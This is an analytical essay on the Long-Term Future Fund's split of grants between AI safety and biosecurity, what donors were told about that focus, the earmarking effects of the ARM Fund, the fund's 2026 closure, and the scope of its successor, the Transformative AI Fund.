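| | AI | Biosecurity | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A: applications | 320 | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Fund A: grants | 64 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
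| Fund B: applications | 240 | 120 | 40 | 400 |
| Fund B: grants | 64 | 8 | 8 | 80 |

Both funds give 80% of their money to AI. Fund A's managers don't need to favour AI to get this result, because they apply one standard to equally good proposals and receive far more of them on AI. A donor comparing the two funds' grant lists, total applications and overall acceptance rates would find no difference, and the LTFF published these kinds of figures. Gleave's description of the LTFF in 2020 combines far more AI applications, as in Fund A, with a low acceptance rate for biosecurity, as in Fund B.

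Acceptance rates for each cause would distinguish the two funds, but they wouldn't prove that Fund B's managers were biased, because its biosecurity proposals might have been worse. To test for bias, outside experts could rate a sample of accepted and rejected proposals without seeing the managers' scores. Comparing different managers' scores for the same applications would also show whether Eth was unusual in marking biosecurity down. A third test would compare the results of grants that only just passed. If the managers had held biosecurity to a higher standard, its borderline grants should have done better on average than the borderline AI grants. But the results of longtermist work are hard to measure, and the LTFF had few biosecurity grants.

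The managers already had much of the data needed for the simpler checks. Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score for the August 2023 post. Sorting that list by cause would have shown the acceptance rates, and probably would have taken no more than a few days.

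## What donors were told, and the move to AI-only funds

Donors to a fund let its managers choose the projects, but may still care which causes their money supports. Suppose a donor wants to split $1,000 equally between AI safety and other threats to the long-term future, and so gives $500 to an AI charity and $500 to the LTFF. If the LTFF divided its $500 in the same proportions as its 2023–24 spending, about $440 would also go to AI, leaving $60 for everything else. A donor who wanted the managers' best judgement would have no reason to complain, but anyone who chooses a fund for its breadth needs to know how it has spent its money.

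### The 2020 dispute over the fund's page

When someone in the December 2020 session asked the managers to name the fund's biggest mistake, Gleave mainly cited unclear messaging, especially to new donors. Gleave said that many donors in a recent survey were disappointed that the fund didn't support work on climate change, and that donors had also told the managers they were surprised by the number of AI grants. Gleave gave no figures for either reaction.

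EA Funds responded to the climate complaint by adding a climate fund run by Founders Pledge, and Vollmer emailed the donors who had complained to suggest switching to it. For donors surprised by the Long-Term Future Fund's focus on AI, the managers edited the fund's page to make that focus clearer.

The commenter who had tallied the grants thought the edited page was still misleading. It accurately stated that grants had so far favoured AI and that the managers expected this to continue, at least in the short term, but only after about 1,500 words. The opening sentence put AI and pandemics side by side. The commenter wanted the accurate account in the first paragraph. Vollmer worried about losing biosecurity applicants, but the commenter thought donors should come first because they were giving money based on what they read.

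One manager defended the opening sentence on different grounds, because a statement of aims would stay accurate in more situations. If an excellent new biosecurity organisation applied in the next round, it might receive most of the money, which a donor who knew only about past grants would not expect. The manager conceded that past grants were the better guide if applications stayed much the same, but said that the aims mattered more for the many new donors choosing between the LTFF and funds for completely different causes, such as animal welfare. The manager would consider adding a percentage breakdown, but feared it would go out of date.

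Biosecurity never came near a majority of the money in any of the later grant lists, which supports the commenter's view. A donor could have predicted the next few years better from past grants than from the opening sentence. The manager could still say that the exceptional application might have come, and that some donors would value a fund ready for it. That is a fair reason to mention the aim, but not to put the fund's actual spending 1,500 words down the page.

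Vollmer's worry is harder to test because nobody knows how many biologists a blunter page would have put off. The commenter's suggested wording might well have deterred some, since it mentioned AI but not pandemics. But an encouraging page also has a drawback if the managers rarely fund the work it encourages, as FJehn complained on applicants' behalf five years later. Another participant asked how far the page should describe past grants and how far the managers' hopes, and the commenter replied that a few sentences could cover both and explain any difference. This was the best suggestion in the discussion. The managers could have written that most of their money had gone to AI and that they wanted more good proposals on pandemics, which would have been honest with donors and still welcomed biologists.

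### The ARM Fund and earmarked gifts

Three years later, the LTFF's managers spun out the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) for donors who wanted to support only AI work. It pays for technical AI safety research, policy work and the training of new people in both. ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) gives three reasons for creating it: safety research had fallen far behind AI progress, AI companies could not be the only guardians of safety, and governments needed careful technical work to regulate well. The staff opened the fund on 27 December, before they had finished preparing it, so that American donors could give before the tax year ended.

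These are good reasons to fund AI safety, but the LTFF already paid for all three kinds of work. A manager later gave a better reason for a second fund, which was that supporters of effective altruism could recommend it to friends, for example in the technology industry, who worried about AI but had no interest in longtermism. The manager also expected the exact difference between a catastrophe and extinction to matter somewhat less in the ARM Fund's grantmaking than in the LTFF's.

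At first the two funds had roughly the same staff. Parikh, Habryka and Chan worked for both, and Gleave advised the ARM Fund. The main practical difference was that the ARM Fund did more active grantmaking, such as trying to get more people working on information security for AI.

On the ARM Fund's *About* page, the staff warned donors about one consequence of this overlap. Gifts to the ARM Fund would go only to AI safety projects, but some applicants would probably apply to both funds. When the ARM Fund funded one of these applicants, the LTFF might have more money left for other work, including biosecurity.

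How much this matters depends on what the LTFF would otherwise have done. Suppose it has $1 million and plans to spend $900,000 on AI and $100,000 on biosecurity. A donor then gives another $100,000 to one of the two funds.

| What happens to the extra $100,000 | Total for AI | Total for biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The donor gives it to the LTFF, which divides it as usual | $990,000 | $110,000 |
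| The ARM Fund pays for a project the LTFF would not have funded | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| The ARM Fund pays for a project the LTFF would have funded, and the LTFF divides the money it saves as usual | $990,000 | $110,000 |
| The ARM Fund pays for a project the LTFF would have funded, and the LTFF spends the money it saves on biosecurity | $900,000 | $200,000 |

The donor's earmark has its full effect if the ARM Fund finds a project that the LTFF would have missed or rejected, which active grantmaking makes more likely. It has no effect if the LTFF would have funded the project anyway and divides the money it saves as usual. In the last row, a donor who wanted to support AI safety has in effect paid for biosecurity.

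The LTFF can cancel out an earmark only up to the amount it would have spent on that cause itself. With $900,000 already going to AI, it could cancel out almost any AI gift. But it could not fully cancel out a $200,000 gift earmarked for biosecurity. Even if it withdrew its own $100,000, biosecurity would still receive $200,000, compared with $120,000 if the donor had given the money without conditions.

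So an earmark for AI was the least likely to change where the money went. Given how the LTFF actually divided its money in 2023–24, moving $100,000 from the LTFF to the ARM Fund would have taken only about $3,000 away from biosecurity. The ARM Fund helped donors mainly by having a name that described what it did.

### The closure and the remaining money

In August 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to step back and close the fund. Parikh gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Unusual grants were difficult to make through CEA, and he and the other managers had projects that seemed more valuable than assessing applications. Other funders had begun making large numbers of AI safety grants, and some wanted help spending billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Parikh thought the field's greater need was for people who notice important but neglected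 ideas and act on them quickly. He doubted that full-time grantmakers would develop this judgement, because they spend too little time doing the work they fund.

These reasons explain why the managers wanted to leave, but they aren't reasons to care less about pandemics or nuclear war. The arrival of new AI funders even seems to weaken the case for funding only AI work, since Zhang had defended the LTFF in 2024 by arguing that few others supported small AI safety projects. But Lowe Lundin, who heads the fund that replaced the LTFF, expects AI wealth to bring in far more money than existing organisations can use, and argues that small early grants are needed to create new ones. If Lundin is right, small AI projects could still be short of money even while the field as a whole has plenty.

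The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of $2.8 million and planned to distribute most of that through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had just started. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to Lundin's new fund, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), as a seed grant.

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can follow one or more evaluators or rank projects themselves. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets for the round, so one with twice the other's budget pays two thirds. If one wants to give the project more than the other does, that donor pays the extra alone. Parikh expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Habryka expected about $2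 million of this to come from the LTFF. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says the first round's grants had been decided by mid-November.

Habryka ran the platform and also helped allocate the LTFF's money. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee, about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader welcomed this but was more concerned about bias in choosing recipients, since many would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered such conflicts inevitable in a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised them. Waiving the fee does not address this bias. Donors had raised similar concerns before, and Vollmer had admitted in 2020 that the fund should have communicated better about conflicts of interest.

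Parikh argued that the managers owed donors the greatest expected impact within the fund's scope, and that Lightcone Commons was comfortably within it. Parikh was right about what the fund was permitted to support, and the plan was also close to what the fund usually supported. If the managers' $2.8 million followed the 2023–24 shares and TAIF spent nothing on biosecurity, about $84,000 of the balance would go to biosecurity, compared with about $111,000 if the LTFF had spent the whole balance in the same proportions. A donor who had read the grant lists would have little reason to object to the $27,000 difference.

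Donors who had relied on the fund's broad description have a stronger complaint. They gave to a fund whose managers could support other work if, say, a new pandemic made it more urgent. The managers rarely used that freedom, but it had some value, and it no longer applies to the money that went to TAIF.

The seed grant is also in some tension with Parikh's reason for retiring the fund's name. He thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team should have to earn its own reputation. Yet the new team received a quarter of the balance. Parikh argued that a fund starting with nothing would have to raise money before it could promise any grants, and he planned to advise the new fund himself.

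Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* treats the transfer as a positive signal, because the LTFF's managers could have granted the money themselves. But Giving What We Can did not extend its favourable 2023 judgement of the LTFF to TAIF. It lists the new fund without recommending it, and expects to evaluate it in early 2027, once there are enough grants to review.

### What the Transformative AI Fund supports

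TAIF opened on 11 August 2026 and mostly makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to new projects. Its managers describe their main aim in EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* as reducing global catastrophic risks from advanced AI through technical research, policy, forecasting and training. They also welcome some work on digital sentience and on how a future with advanced AI could go especially well. TAIF therefore keeps part of the LTFF's interest in trajectory changes, where AI is involved, but drops most work on other catastrophes.

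The managers say that donors who doubt AI will be transformative or dangerous should probably give elsewhere. This is much clearer than the page the commenter criticised in 2020, and the fund's name also makes its focus on AI clear. But EA Funds no longer offers a broad fund for catastrophic risks. According to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the platform's other three funds cover animal welfare, global health and development, and the infrastructure of effective altruism.

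For now, TAIF supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. When the fund opened, Lundin said this was because the team saw fewer opportunities in those fields and had limited expertise in them.

A shortage of opportunities may partly reflect where the team is looking. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders, received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and chose 12, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Many people evidently wanted to work on nuclear risk, but it is unknown how many of the rejected proposals were good. The grants awarded averaged about $450,000, far more than a typical TAIF grant.

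The lack of expertise is a more convincing reason, at least at the start. Lundin was the only full-time grantmaker when TAIF opened, and was hiring one colleague, who had to know the AI field well. It makes sense for such a small team to begin with what it understands. But even with the exclusion, the fund still needs biologists to judge projects that combine biology with AI.

A test of whether an AI model can help a novice design a dangerous pathogen would clearly fall within that overlap, as would a study of how AI could mislead officers in a nuclear command centre, but a general history of nuclear accidents would not. Zaslavsky's machine-learning models for detecting engineered pathogens, which the LTFF funded in 2022–23, are harder to place because they use AI but would be just as useful against pathogens engineered without it.

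Protective equipment for pandemics is the hardest case to classify. A mask protects its wearer equally well whether a pathogen is natural, made by hand or designed with AI, so research on masks looks like ordinary biosecurity. But Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI is making biological weapons easier to build, and that physical defences can't improve as quickly as AI-assisted attacks. If they are right, better masks would reduce one of the main catastrophic risks from AI.

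If TAIF accepted that argument, almost any defence against pandemics would qualify and the exclusion would have little effect. If it rejected the argument, it could pay someone to measure how much AI helps an attacker but not to develop masks that would protect people from the attack. Going by the wording, TAIF would probably reject it, since the managers define the overlap by the subject of the work. This definition makes applications easier to sort, but it could rule out some of the most effective ways to reduce the danger.

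TAIF's grants should eventually show the limits of its scope. Lundin promised quarterly reports with a breakdown by cause, which the LTFF did not regularly provide, and said the first would appear before the end of 2026.

In the meantime, people with small projects on pandemics or nuclear war have few obvious places to apply. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mostly makes much larger biosecurity grants. People seeking smaller grants could post a project on Manifund or try Lightcone Commons, which accepts individuals, companies and charities from most countries, according to its *Apply for funding* page. Lightcone Commons has no fixed list of causes, but its donors decide what to fund, and Habryka expected most first-round donors to focus on AI.
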